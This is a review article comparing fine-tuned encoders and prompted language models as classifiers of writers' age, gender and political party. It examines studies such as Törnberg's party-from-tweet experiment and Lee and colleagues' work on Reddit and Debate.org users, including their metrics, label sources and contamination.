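# Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models as baselines for demographic classification

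## How the two kinds of classifier work and what a baseline is for

Demographic classification is the task of assigning a person to a category, such as an age band, gender, ethnicity or political party, based on text they wrote. It is part of author profiling, which also covers traits such as personality and native language. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, saw uses for it in forensics, security and commerce. Police may want a profile of whoever wrote a threatening letter, and a company may want to know what sort of people review its products. Social scientists have since started using it too, because they increasingly study posts instead of running surveys and need to know whose opinions they are counting.

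Researchers now classify writers by demographic category with either a fine-tuned encoder or a prompted large language model (LLM). A fine-tuned encoder is a small pretrained network of the BERT family that researchers train further on texts whose writers' categories are known. A prompted LLM is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that researchers instruct in words without changing its weights. Studies often use one method as the baseline for the other, meaning the reference method whose score readers use to judge the other's.

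### Labels that belong to the writer

Demographic classification differs from most text classification because the label describes the writer rather than the text. A careful reader can check whether a film review is favourable, but a text may hold little evidence of its writer's demographic category. "The bus was late again" could come from anybody. Suppose that, of all the people who would write a given text x, a share P(k | x) belongs to category k. The best guess for x is the category with the largest share, so the best accuracy any method can reach is the average of max P(k | x) over all texts. This limit is below 100% whenever people from different categories write the same text. A bigger model cannot raise it, but more text from each writer can.

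In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) measured the difficulty with an online game. Players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's gender and age. Each of the 200 users received about 210 guesses. The majority guess on gender was right for 84% of users, and for 10.5% of users both the crowd and a simple word-based classifier were wrong. One 16-year-old boy tweeted mostly with female friends and used hearts as they did, and 77% of the 181 players who guessed his gender thought he was a girl. On age, the crowd's average guess was off by 4.8 years, and players consistently guessed older users too young. Nguyen and colleagues rightly do not treat the crowd's score as a ceiling, since a machine may pick up cues that people miss, but the boy's tweets would mislead a machine for the same reason they misled the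 players.

Researchers also have to get the labels from somewhere, and each source brings its own error:

- **Records.** Liu, Singh and Mneimneh (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Classic and Deep Learning Models*, took the gender and age of Twitter users from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. Such records are mostly accurate, but they cover people notable enough to have an entry, who may not write like everyone else.
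- **Self-reports.** Users announce birthdays or state their age in a profile. O'Connor, Golder and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, a review of 74 studies of Twitter users, warn that younger people are likelier to state their age, that some people misstate it, and that an old profile may give an age the user has long passed.
- **Proxies.** A first name can stand in for gender and membership of a forum for almost anything. Names fail where they are unisex or come from a culture that the name list covers badly, and by one estimate in the review they leave 52% of users without a label. A forum for parents has members without children.
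- **Human judgement.** Annotators look at the profile and decide. One study in the review checked crowd workers against LinkedIn pages, electoral rolls and similar evidence, and found them right about age only some 60% of the time.

O'Connor and colleagues consider asking users the most reliable way to get demographic labels. Few studies have the resources to do this, so "ground truth" in this field usually means the label that a study treats as correct. How the categories are defined matters as much as where the labels come from. Bar-Ilan University's widely used *The Blog Authorship Corpus* has a "20s" group aged 23 to 27 and a "30s" group aged 33 to 47, with nobody aged 28 to 32. This gap makes the groups easier to tell apart than they would be on a real website, where a classifier would also have to place 30-year-olds.

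### The fine-tuned encoder

An example task is to place the writer of a forum post in one of three age bands: under 25, 25 to 44, or 45 and over. One invented post reads, "Third night shift this week and the baby is teething. My back was better at 30 lol."

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, the standard encoder, at Google. A program first cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model. Twelve layers then recompute every vector, each time mixing in information from the tokens on both sides. By the last layer, the vector for "30" in "my back was better at 30" differs from the vector for "30" in a price. The network learned to do this in pretraining, when Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the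 tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and trained it to fill them in.

For classification only one vector counts, the final vector of the marker at the front. Call it h. It serves as a summary of the whole post. A small new layer, consisting of a weight matrix W with one row per category and an offset b, turns h into one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

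p = softmax(Wh + b), where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) and z = Wh + b.

If the scores for the post are −1.0, 1.4 and 0.3, the probabilities are 0.06 for under 25, 0.70 for 25 to 44 and 0.23 for 45 and over, so the classifier predicts 25 to 44.

W and b start out random, so this answer is useful only after training on labelled posts. For each post, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true category. The loss is 0.35 if the writer is 34 and 1.45 if she is 52. To reduce the loss, the program adjusts W, b and all 110 million weights of the pretrained network, pushing the true category's score up in proportion to 1 − p_y and every other category's score down in proportion to its p_k. Devlin and colleagues ran three passes over the training data, tried four learning rates and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. This took at most a few hours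 on a single graphics processor.

Including the grandmother does no harm, because over thousands of posts the opposing pushes balance out and p_k moves towards the share of writers of such posts who belong to category k. This share is P(k | x) from above, but only among the writers in the training data, so the encoder learns that forum's mix of ages along with its slang, and also any errors in the labels. BERT also takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long posting history has to be split into pieces.

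### The prompted language model

A prompted LLM classifies posts without being trained for the task. The researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction (estimate the age band of the person who wrote this forum post), the list of three labels, the post itself, and usually a request to answer with the label only. The model continues the prompt one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. If the continuation is "25 to 44", a short program matches it to the label list and records the prediction. This is zero-shot prompting; in few-shot prompting, the researcher also includes a few posts with their correct labels in the prompt.

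A prompted model's answer can be hard to parse because the model may return "probably mid-thirties", offer two age bands, or decline to guess about a stranger. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) asked nine models for their reasoning and top three guesses in a fixed format. GPT-4 kept to the format, but the other models commonly had trouble with it. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 reformat the answers that didn't follow it, and read by hand any that still failed to parse. Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models 2.8% and Meta's Llama 2 none. A study that counts refusals as errors will report a different score from one that drops them.

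A prompted model's strength is its general knowledge. It can infer that the parent of a teething baby is probably between 25 and 44, and that someone who looks back on being 30 is older than that. But unless the prompt supplies it, the model has no information about this forum, its mix of ages or how the study drew its categories, so it falls back on tendencies from its training. *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling* (Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models could infer singers' gender and world region from song lyrics, with no training examples. The best model reached 76% on gender and 44% on region, where a random guess among the six regions would be right 17% of the time. Most of the models leaned towards North America, although the test set had equal numbers from each region. An encoder trained on those lyrics would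 have learned from its data that the regions were equally common.

### Simpler comparators

A bag-of-words model represents a text only by which words occur in it and how often. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word, so "teething" might count towards ages 25 to 44 and "lol" towards under 25. The model ignores word order, so it loses the meaning of phrases like "better at 30". It trains in seconds and its weights can be inspected.

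Frozen embeddings lie between word counts and full fine-tuning. A pretrained model converts each text into a vector once, and only a simple classifier on top is trained. The choice of vector matters a great deal. Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's summary vector h is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning, so a poor result from a classifier trained on frozen h is little evidence about how a fine-tuned BERT would perform. Liu and colleagues instead averaged BERT's output over the tokens of each tweet, and also tried a version already trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The sentence vectors beat the word-based models at predicting gender. The difference was marginal for age, where Liu and colleagues concluded that simpler models were a reasonable choice.

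### Scoring a classifier

Suppose that a classifier sorts 100 forum writers into the three bands, with these invented results:

| True band | Predicted under 25 | Predicted 25 to 44 | Predicted 45 and over | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 to 44 | 6 | 56 | 8 | 70 |
| 45 and over | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total predicted | 12 | 68 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of people the classifier put in the right band, which is (6 + 56 + 12) out of 100, or 74%. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each band. The classifier put 12 people in the youngest band and 6 of them belonged there, so its precision for that band is 0.50. Ten people were under 25 and it identified 6 of them, so its recall is 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55 for the youngest band, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest.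 Macro F1 is the average of the three, 0.65, so each band counts equally however few people it holds.

Now replace the classifier with a rule that ignores the text and answers "25 to 44" every time. Its accuracy is 70%, only four points lower. Its macro F1 is 0.27, because F1 is zero for the two bands it never predicts. The same thing happens with real populations. O'Connor and colleagues cite an estimate that 68.5% of Twitter users in January 2021 were male, so on a random sample of accounts the constant answer "male" would be 68.5% accurate, with a macro F1 of about 0.41. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women it would be 50% accurate. An accuracy figure without the class shares beside it is close to useless. (All these scores also depend on the cut-off at which a probability becomes a label; average precision, a measure of ranking, avoids that.)

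### What a baseline is for

The most familiar use of a baseline is to test whether a new method improves on the alternatives. For this, the baseline should be the best method a competent person would otherwise have used, with the same labelled data and a fair amount of tuning. The results table should also include the constant guess as a floor, but beating it is not enough. If the new method is a prompted LLM and a thousand labelled texts are available, the baseline should be a properly fine-tuned encoder. A bag-of-words model is sufficient only if it performs just as well.

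Privacy researchers want to know how much a text reveals about the person who wrote it. They need to consider the strongest attack anyone could mount, because a stronger classifier may succeed where a weak one fails. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed every place name it detected, among other details, and GPT-4's accuracy on the writers' locations fell from about 86% to about 55%. A word-count model might well have dropped to chance, which would have made the tool look effective. Any measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the text reveals. Researchers also need to compare the score with the accuracy an attacker could get by guessing without reading the text, which can be high in an unbalanced population.

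In population measurement, such as estimating the share of young people among users discussing a vaccine, individual labels matter little as long as the errors cancel. In the table above, the classifier misplaced 26 people out of 100, yet its totals of 12, 68 and 20 are very near the true 10, 70 and 20. The errors may not cancel elsewhere. On a forum whose true shares are 40, 40 and 20, the same classifier, with the same error rates within each band, would give totals of about 27, 56 and 17. An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true shares, provided that the rates hold on the new forum. This use therefore calls for a cheap classifier with known errors for each group, checked against a survey or a sample of users whose categories are certain. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) is an example of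 this use. O'Connor and colleagues list an F1 of 0.92 for its system on gender but only 0.52 on four age bands, low enough that raw counts by age would need correction.

### From word counts to prompts

Early work relied on vocabulary. Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, analysed tens of thousands of blogs, close to 300 million words, and found differences in style and content that were large enough to predict a blogger's gender and age group. Argamon and colleagues described the general method: collect labelled texts, compute features of content, such as topics, and of style, such as the use of function words, and train a classifier. From 2013 the PAN workshops made this an annual competition, in which teams trained on common data and the organisers scored them on the same hidden test set. In PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), teams had to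 predict age band and gender together, with six possible combinations. The best of 21 teams classified 38.9% of the English documents correctly, against a baseline of 16.5%, and two teams scored below the baseline.

By its sixth edition, the competition had moved to predicting the gender of Twitter users, with 100 tweets per user and equal numbers of men and women. *Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2018) reports 74.11% accuracy on English for its baseline, a bag-of-words model using the 5,000 most common words. The best text-only entry reached 82.21% with n-grams, which are short runs of words or letters. The overall winner used neural networks, and PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) reports its accuracy as 79.68% on English text alone and 85.84% with the users' pictures added. BERT appeared in autumn 2018, but researchers in the field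 were slow to adopt it. Liu and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that had used it for demographic inference in the way they did, and O'Connor and colleagues found that a large share of the studies published since 2017 still relied on traditional machine learning. O'Connor's team could not say which method was best, because nearly every study had its own test set.

Staab and colleagues then showed that a model could classify many attributes at once without training on the task. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016 and labelled eight attributes by hand, among them age, sex, location, income and education. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with age at 78.3%. Larger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model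 scoring 51% and the largest 66%. Staab and colleagues estimated that using a model would cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and take a 240th of the time.

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a human annotator, counting only labels of which the annotator was at least "quite certain". The researchers made these labels by reading the profiles, with the help of forum names that the models did not see. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels. The annotators found enough evidence to assign 1,184, and 1,066 of those passed the certainty test, so the score covers about one in four of the possible labels. A second annotator went over about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 labels, so the human readings were at least consistent. GPT-4's accuracy on a Reddit user picked at random would surely be lower.

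An appendix to Staab and colleagues' paper comes closer to a comparison with trained classifiers. They gave GPT-4 the English tweets of 1,900 users from the PAN 2018 training data, which came with gender labels, and it classified the gender of 90.2% of them correctly without any examples. The best PAN entry had scored 82.21%, but on different users from the same corpus, because Staab and colleagues had no access to the official test set. The eight-point gap is too large to be chance on samples of this size. GPT-4 may have seen some of the tweets, or facts about their writers, in pretraining (contamination), which would inflate its score. The larger problem is that the 82.21% came from an n-gram classifier trained in 2018 on 3,000 users, and Staab and colleagues did not run a fine-tuned encoder on the same tweets.

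## Guessing a politician's party from one tweet

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, tested a prompted LLM and a fine-tuned encoder on the same texts, whereas Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an older n-gram classifier tested on different users. Törnberg's task was to name a politician's party from a single tweet. GPT-4 did best in all eleven countries, and in the United States it also beat crowd workers and political scientists. The study is strong evidence of how well a 2023 model could do this task without being trained for it. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuned encoders, because the one he chose was weak for the American tweets and unsuitable for many of the others.

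### The experiment

Törnberg took his tweets from *The Twitter Parliamentarian Database* (van Vliet, 2020), which covers the members of 26 national parliaments and the European Parliament. He kept the countries that held an election during the period and had at least 100 usable tweets from each of the two largest parties. He excluded retweets, replies, tweets with a link and tweets shorter than 100 characters. He drew 250 tweets at random from each party, all from the run-up to the election. Sweden, New Zealand and Poland had too few, so he used 100 per party there. Each test set was split evenly between the two parties, so random guessing would score 50%.

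The LLM was gpt-4-0314, a snapshot of GPT-4 from March 2023. The prompt was zero-shot, always in English, and gave the country, the dates of the two months before the election and the names of the two parties. It included instructions to use knowledge of that country's politics and to make a best guess even when a message held too little information.

For each country Törnberg also trained two classifiers on 5,000 messages from each party: naive Bayes, a simple bag-of-words model, and BERT, which he fine-tuned in three passes over the data. For the American tweets he added human coders. Ten crowd workers on Amazon's MTurk platform labelled each tweet, and so did three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field. These are the results for the 500 American tweets, with the accuracies converted into counts:

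| Method | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.934 | 467 | 33 |
| Experts, majority answer | 0.860 | 430 | 70 |
| Crowd workers, majority answer | 0.854 | 427 | 73 |
| Experts, average | 0.830 | 415 | 85 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.808 | 404 | 96 |
| Crowd workers, average | 0.804 | 402 | 98 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.792 | 396 | 104 |

GPT-4 made about a third as many mistakes as BERT. The margin of error on BERT's accuracy is roughly 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain GPT-4's 12.6-point lead. BERT classified only eight more tweets correctly than naive Bayes, a difference chance could easily produce.

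An earlier version of the study, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers* (Törnberg, 2023), covered only the American tweets, all by senators, and had no trained classifiers. Törnberg ran GPT-4 five times at a low randomness setting and five times at a high one, and the average accuracy hardly changed. He also rejected the work of any crowd worker who did no better than chance. If he kept that rule for the later article, the crowd's 0.854 is slightly inflated, because he selected the workers partly for their accuracy.

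Accuracy was lower outside the United States. GPT-4 was still the most accurate everywhere, but its lead over the trained models was not statistically significant in every country. In the three countries with 200 test messages, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

### Scoring against party records

Politicians' parties are on the public record, so Törnberg did not need human annotators to label the tweets. Most studies that compare prompted and trained classifiers use human annotation as ground truth, and he argues that this favours the trained model. An encoder trained on annotators' labels also learns their mistakes, and when the test labels come from the same annotators, repeating those mistakes is scored as correct.

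In his study, the experts' majority answer was wrong for 70 of the 500 tweets. If he had used it as ground truth, a classifier that named the correct party every time would have scored 86%, and GPT-4 would have scored between 79% and 93%, depending on how many of its 33 mistakes the expert majority also made.

An encoder trained on the experts' labels would have had an easier time matching them, because some of the experts' mistakes follow a pattern. For example, two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers attributed a Republican's tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Democrat. If experts habitually label tweets about disability as Democratic, an encoder would learn this pattern from the training set. Scored against the experts' labels, it would be marked correct on this tweet, while GPT-4, which correctly answered "Republican", would be marked wrong.

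Törnberg could also score the human coders, because the correct answers came from party records rather than from the coders' own labels. The drawback is that nobody could work out the party from some tweets, such as a politician's birthday wishes to a member of staff. Human annotation is better suited to measuring what a reader would take from the text.

### Word associations and background knowledge

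Törnberg read through every tweet that each method got wrong. To see why the trained models failed where they did, it helps to look at how naive Bayes reaches a decision. For two equally common parties it adds up one number per word:

score = Σ n_w × log [P(w | Republican) / P(w | Democrat)]

Here n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the tweet, and the probabilities come from word counts in the training data. The classifier guesses Republican if the total is positive and Democrat if it is negative.

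One senator wrote that Wisconsin was running out of intensive care beds, that Vice President Pence had just held "a superspreader event" there and that President Trump had one planned for the next day. Both trained models got the senator's party wrong. Törnberg's explanation is that no word in the tweet is strongly tied to either party, so adding up the evidence from each word reveals little. A person can easily see that a Republican would be unlikely to describe a Trump rally that way. BERT was at a further disadvantage because its pretraining ended in 2018, so its only information about the pandemic came from the 10,000 training tweets.

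GPT-4 correctly classified every tweet on which the human coders agreed on the right answer. One senator wrote of a friend, neighbour and mother who might soon sit on the country's highest court. BERT got the tweet wrong, seven of the ten crowd workers got it right, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When asked to explain, GPT-4 named Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had just nominated to the Supreme Court. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, so the evidence for background knowledge is the pattern of right answers rather than the reasons given.

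Trained models have the advantage of using cues no human coder would know. Törnberg's example is an obscure user handle that only one party's members mention. Suppose the handle of a local union branch occurs six times in the Democrats' training tweets and never in the Republicans'. If the two sets of training texts are equally long and we add one to every count, the usual correction, the handle alone favors the Democrats by 7 to 1.

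Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, fine-tuned BERT to tell Republicans' questions in congressional hearings from Democrats'. It was right 59% of the time when they removed the speakers' names from the transcripts and 92% when they left them in. They suggest that BERT had learned the names' partisan associations in pretraining. A simpler possibility is that the same members of Congress spoke in both the training and the test data, so the classifier only had to learn which name went with which party.

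Törnberg's trained models may have had similar help. He excluded the test messages from the training data but does not report excluding their authors, and all 500 American test tweets came from the Senate, which has 100 members. Any overlap in authors would have favoured BERT, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 won. If the two sets had shared no authors, the trained models would probably have done somewhat worse.

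### An English encoder for eleven countries

The only encoder Törnberg names is bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT pretrained only on English. Most countries in the database do not use English, and the eleven he studies include Sweden, Poland and Turkey, where politicians mostly tweet in their own languages.

An English encoder handles Polish or Turkish tweets badly from tokenization onward. Its vocabulary consists of English words and fragments, so it breaks most Polish or Turkish words into short pieces that meant nothing in particular during pretraining. The "uncased" version also lowercases everything and strips accents. This turns *sąd*, the Polish word for a court, into *sad*, which means "orchard" in Polish and which the encoder knows as the English word for unhappy. The error matters for predicting party because the courts are a major subject of political argument in Poland. Fine-tuning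 can still teach the encoder that certain fragments, names and hashtags go with a party, but the encoder starts with almost none of the knowledge of the language that makes pretraining useful.

This mismatch could explain much of GPT-4's lead over BERT in the countries that do not use English. It cannot explain the American result or GPT-4's lead over naive Bayes, which learns its vocabulary from the training tweets and works equally well in any language that puts spaces between words. The British result also suggests another cause. Törnberg writes that the trained models did worst in the United Kingdom, although elsewhere in the article he says that every model did worst in Sweden. Either way, the trained models struggled on British tweets, which are in English, the language BERT was trained on, while GPT-4 did relatively well on them.

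It is easy to choose an encoder that better matches the language of the text. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) used a BERT model pretrained on German to predict the party of Austrian members of parliament. The data covered 88,219 speeches from 1996 to 2018 and nine parties, and no member's speeches appeared in both the training and test data. On single speeches, the F1 score was about 0.6 for the four main parties and close to zero for the smallest. When they averaged the predictions over all of a member's speeches, the F1 for the main parties rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. After they left out the 10% of members with the fewest speeches, the model predicted the right party for 88.6% of the rest.

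Their bag-of-words logistic regression did worse than BERT. Averaged over each member's speeches, it scored 0.78 for the Social Democrats and 0.72 for the Greens, compared with BERT's 0.89 and 0.85. For the far-right FPÖ, the two models scored almost the same. The errors had the same cause as on the American tweets. A Social Democrat who spoke warmly of immigration could be assigned to a right-wing party because the speech contained the word "immigration". Sulollari and colleagues considered prompting an LLM but decided that BERT was good enough with a fraction of the computing, so their study does not show which method is better.

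A single multilingual encoder can also cover many countries. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, a study of speeches in 28 European parliaments, the ParlaCAP team (2026) continued the pretraining of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on parliamentary text and then fine-tuned it to label the topic of a speech. The best version performed about as well as GPT-4o. The result applies only partly to guessing party, because topic is easier to identify from a speech and the training labels came from an LLM. It does show that the language problem in Törnberg's baseline could be solved, and XLM-RoBERTa was available when he ran his experiment.

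### How much better could BERT have been?

BERT may have underperformed even on American tweets. Törnberg reports one set of training settings and mentions no tuning of the kind that Devlin and colleagues did. BERT was pretrained on edited prose, which is very different from tweets full of handles and hashtags. It also barely beat naive Bayes, which suggests it learned little beyond which words go with which party.

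A narrow margin over word counts does not prove that the training was careless, though. Sulollari and colleagues cite an Australian study of parliamentary debates in which word-count methods beat BERT. The amount of training data may matter more. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, trained BERT and a naive Bayes model on about a million tweets by members of Congress, a hundred times as many as Törnberg used. Each model then placed 899 newer tweets on a left-right scale. The correlation with crowd workers' average placements was 0.78 for BERT and 0.66 for naive Bayes, a much clearer gap than eight tweets in 500.

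The training period probably lowered BERT's accuracy too. Törnberg trained it on messages from the whole span of the database and tested it on messages from the last weeks of a campaign, so only a small part of the training data can have dealt with the Barrett nomination or the pandemic. In other countries, parties may also have moved in or out of government over the years, which changes how they talk. Sulollari and colleagues found that Austrian parties sounded more alike while they governed together, and that opposition parties moved away from them. A classifier trained on several years at once averages over such changes. The United States had fewer of them, because Trump was president from the start of the database in September 2017 until after the test period.

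GPT-4 had the dates in its prompt. This was fair, since any researcher would know them, but BERT should have had the same information. Törnberg could have put the date at the start of each training text, or trained BERT on earlier tweets from the same campaign.

A better encoder would have had to correct 63 of BERT's 96 mistakes to match GPT-4 in the United States. Tuning and fresher data alone seem unlikely to achieve that, since three political scientists pooling their answers still made 70 mistakes. A stronger baseline would very likely have narrowed the gap without closing it.

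### Whether GPT-4 remembered the tweets

Contamination could have inflated GPT-4's score. Its pretraining data ran to September 2021, and the American tweets date from September to November 2020. Newspapers and websites quote senators' tweets alongside the senator's name and party, so the pretraining data may have included some of these tweets.

Suppose GPT-4 recognised a share m of the tweets from memory, answered those correctly, and reached accuracy a on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be m + (1 − m)a. If it was no better than BERT on the tweets it didn't recognise (a = 0.808), m would have to be about 0.66 to give the overall accuracy of 0.934. GPT-4 would have had to recognise two in three tweets from a random sample, most of which nobody had reason to quote. If it recognised one in five, its accuracy on the others would still be about 92%.

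GPT-4's score is suspiciously high, given that Törnberg describes a significant share of the messages as nearly impossible to guess. Guesses on such messages would be right about half the time. GPT-4 made only 33 mistakes, so there can have been at most about 66 such messages, or 13% of the total. Either the share of unguessable messages was fairly small, which is plausible after he had removed short messages and links, or GPT-4 had information from outside the text.

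Tweets written after September 2021 offer a partial check. *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) used the same snapshot of GPT-4 to rate 900 tweets that members of Congress had posted between January and May 2023. The model rated how typical each tweet was of a party on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as a prediction of that party. Close to 80% of the predictions were correct.

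This is well below 93.4%, but the gap does not show that memory made the difference. A typicality score is an indirect way to get a party, and the newer tweets came from outside a campaign, could be as short as three tokens, and often had little to do with politics. When Le Mens and Gallego later asked a newer version of GPT-4 to place the same tweets on the left-right scale, it found political content in only 614 of 899. A model that identified the party correctly for 95% of those and guessed the rest would score 81% overall.

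On the tweets it placed, that version of GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.90 with the crowd ratings, against 0.78 for BERT. So GPT-4 could read political tweets well without having seen them before. The figures are less useful for comparing the two models, because BERT had to score all 899 tweets, including the 285 that GPT-4 declined. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which placed 840 of the tweets, reached 0.76. BERT had also learned to predict the author's party, while the test measured agreement with people's impressions of the text. GPT-4 was asked the same question as the crowd workers.

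Törnberg also repeated the analysis on randomly selected users, whose party is not public and so is unlikely to be in any pretraining data, to verify that GPT-4 performs similarly on them. The main article gives no score for this check. According to the notes in cssmodels, the online repository for his code and data, expert coders labeled these users, so the check can show only that GPT-4 agrees with experts, who individually got 83% of the senators' tweets right. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) and other work examine how well models infer the party of ordinary users.

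### Later comparisons

Rudra and colleagues come closest to repeating Törnberg's comparison with newer models, but unlike Törnberg, they found that the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted ones. They fine-tuned BERT on questions from congressional hearings and prompted five open models, including Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, on a random sample of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. Given only the question, the prompted models scored between 50.0% and 55.9%, where always guessing the more common party would score 52.1%. BERT scored 59.0%, where the same baseline would score 51.7%.

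In the paper's own results, four of the five models beat the floor, which contradicts its conclusion that prompting fails to do so. The best model's lead of 3.8 points on a sample of 10,000 is far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 reached 60.8% when the prompt included the witness's answer as well as the question. That is higher than BERT's score on questions alone, but the two scores are for different texts.

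The prompts also put the LLMs at a disadvantage. They included "Independent" as a third option, which was never correct because the researchers had left independents out. They also gave no date, although the hearings spanned twenty years in which both parties held the presidency. Törnberg's prompt had included this kind of context. The low scores for every method suggest that it is usually hard to tell a politician's party from a question they ask a witness.

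Newer commercial models have been tested on political text, but without a fine-tuned model for comparison. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, prompted nine models on 34 political science classification tasks, such as identifying stance, tone and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1, at 0.668, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.660. Gemma 4, an open model that Hilbig ran on a laptop, reached 0.648. A researcher repeating Törnberg's study today could therefore prompt a local model that does not change between runs. Hilbig could not rule out that the models had seen the test data, and notes that fine-tuned models may be cheaper and more reliable when there are many labelled texts and a fixed set of labels.

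Nobody appears to have rerun Törnberg's eleven-country test with a multilingual encoder and a current LLM. A rerun would need new American tweets, because every current model's pretraining data extends well past the 2020 election.

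## Inferring the party of ordinary users from their online posts

Ordinary internet users are harder to classify by party than politicians, because no public record lists their party and most of their posts have little to do with politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (March 2026), Lee and colleagues prompted two LLMs to guess whether a user leaned Republican or Democratic, and trained ten conventional classifiers to do the same. GPT-4o did best on both sites they studied, by a wide margin on political texts and a narrow one on the rest. They did not fine-tune an encoder, so the study offers only indirect evidence about how well one would have done.

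### Two groups of users

The first group comes from Debate.org, a site where two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds and other users voted on the winner. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, released 78,376 of its debates and the profiles of 45,348 users, who could state their age, income, religion and party. Lee and colleagues kept the 3,511 debaters who had listed themselves as Democrats (1,735) or Republicans (1,776). They joined everything a user wrote in one debate into a single text, for a total of 22,265 texts. They counted debates filed under "Politics" as political and those in the other 22 categories as general.

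These labels come from profiles that users filled in voluntarily, and the self-reported details are not fully reliable. *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), a study of social bias in debate texts, includes the same caution. Only about 8% of the site's debaters named a main party, and they probably care more about politics than the rest.

Reddit has no profile field for party, so Lee and colleagues used participation in partisan forums as a proxy. In September 2024 they collected the comments under the month's 1,000 most popular posts in r/Conservative and in r/democrats. They dropped users whose comments had a negative average score, since the forum's regulars evidently disliked them, and drew 1,000 of the remaining users from each forum. They then gathered up to 100 recent comments per user from anywhere on Reddit except those two forums, and joined each user's comments from the same forum.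 After filtering, 45,960 texts by 1,992 users remained.

To check whether forum is a good proxy for party, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed which forum each came from. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. Well-liked comments in a partisan forum therefore sound partisan, but this doesn't establish which party their writers would name if asked. These writers are also more politically engaged than the average voter, which should make them easier to classify.

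### Prompts, classifiers and scores

The LLMs were Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Each prompt contained one text and a request to name the party it fitted best, with a confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was prompted zero-shot. Llama often broke the required format, so its prompt also included two invented examples, including a sentence supporting universal healthcare, which was labelled Democratic.

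For the trained classifiers, Lee and colleagues turned each text into numbers in two ways. One was TF-IDF, a bag-of-words representation that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. The other was a frozen Sentence-BERT embedding, the kind of sentence vector that Liu and colleagues had tried on tweets. On each representation they trained naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and two methods that combine many decision trees. They scored all ten combinations by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating until every fifth had served as the test set.

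The table gives macro F1 on single texts. The two parties are nearly equally represented, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and the F1 is close to accuracy.

| Method | Debate.org, all | Debate.org, political | Debate.org, general | Reddit, all | Reddit, political | Reddit, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.520 |
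| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.659 | 0.553 |
| Sentence-BERT, logistic regression | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.577 | 0.652 | 0.568 |
| Sentence-BERT, naive Bayes | 0.544 | 0.540 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.633 | 0.579 |

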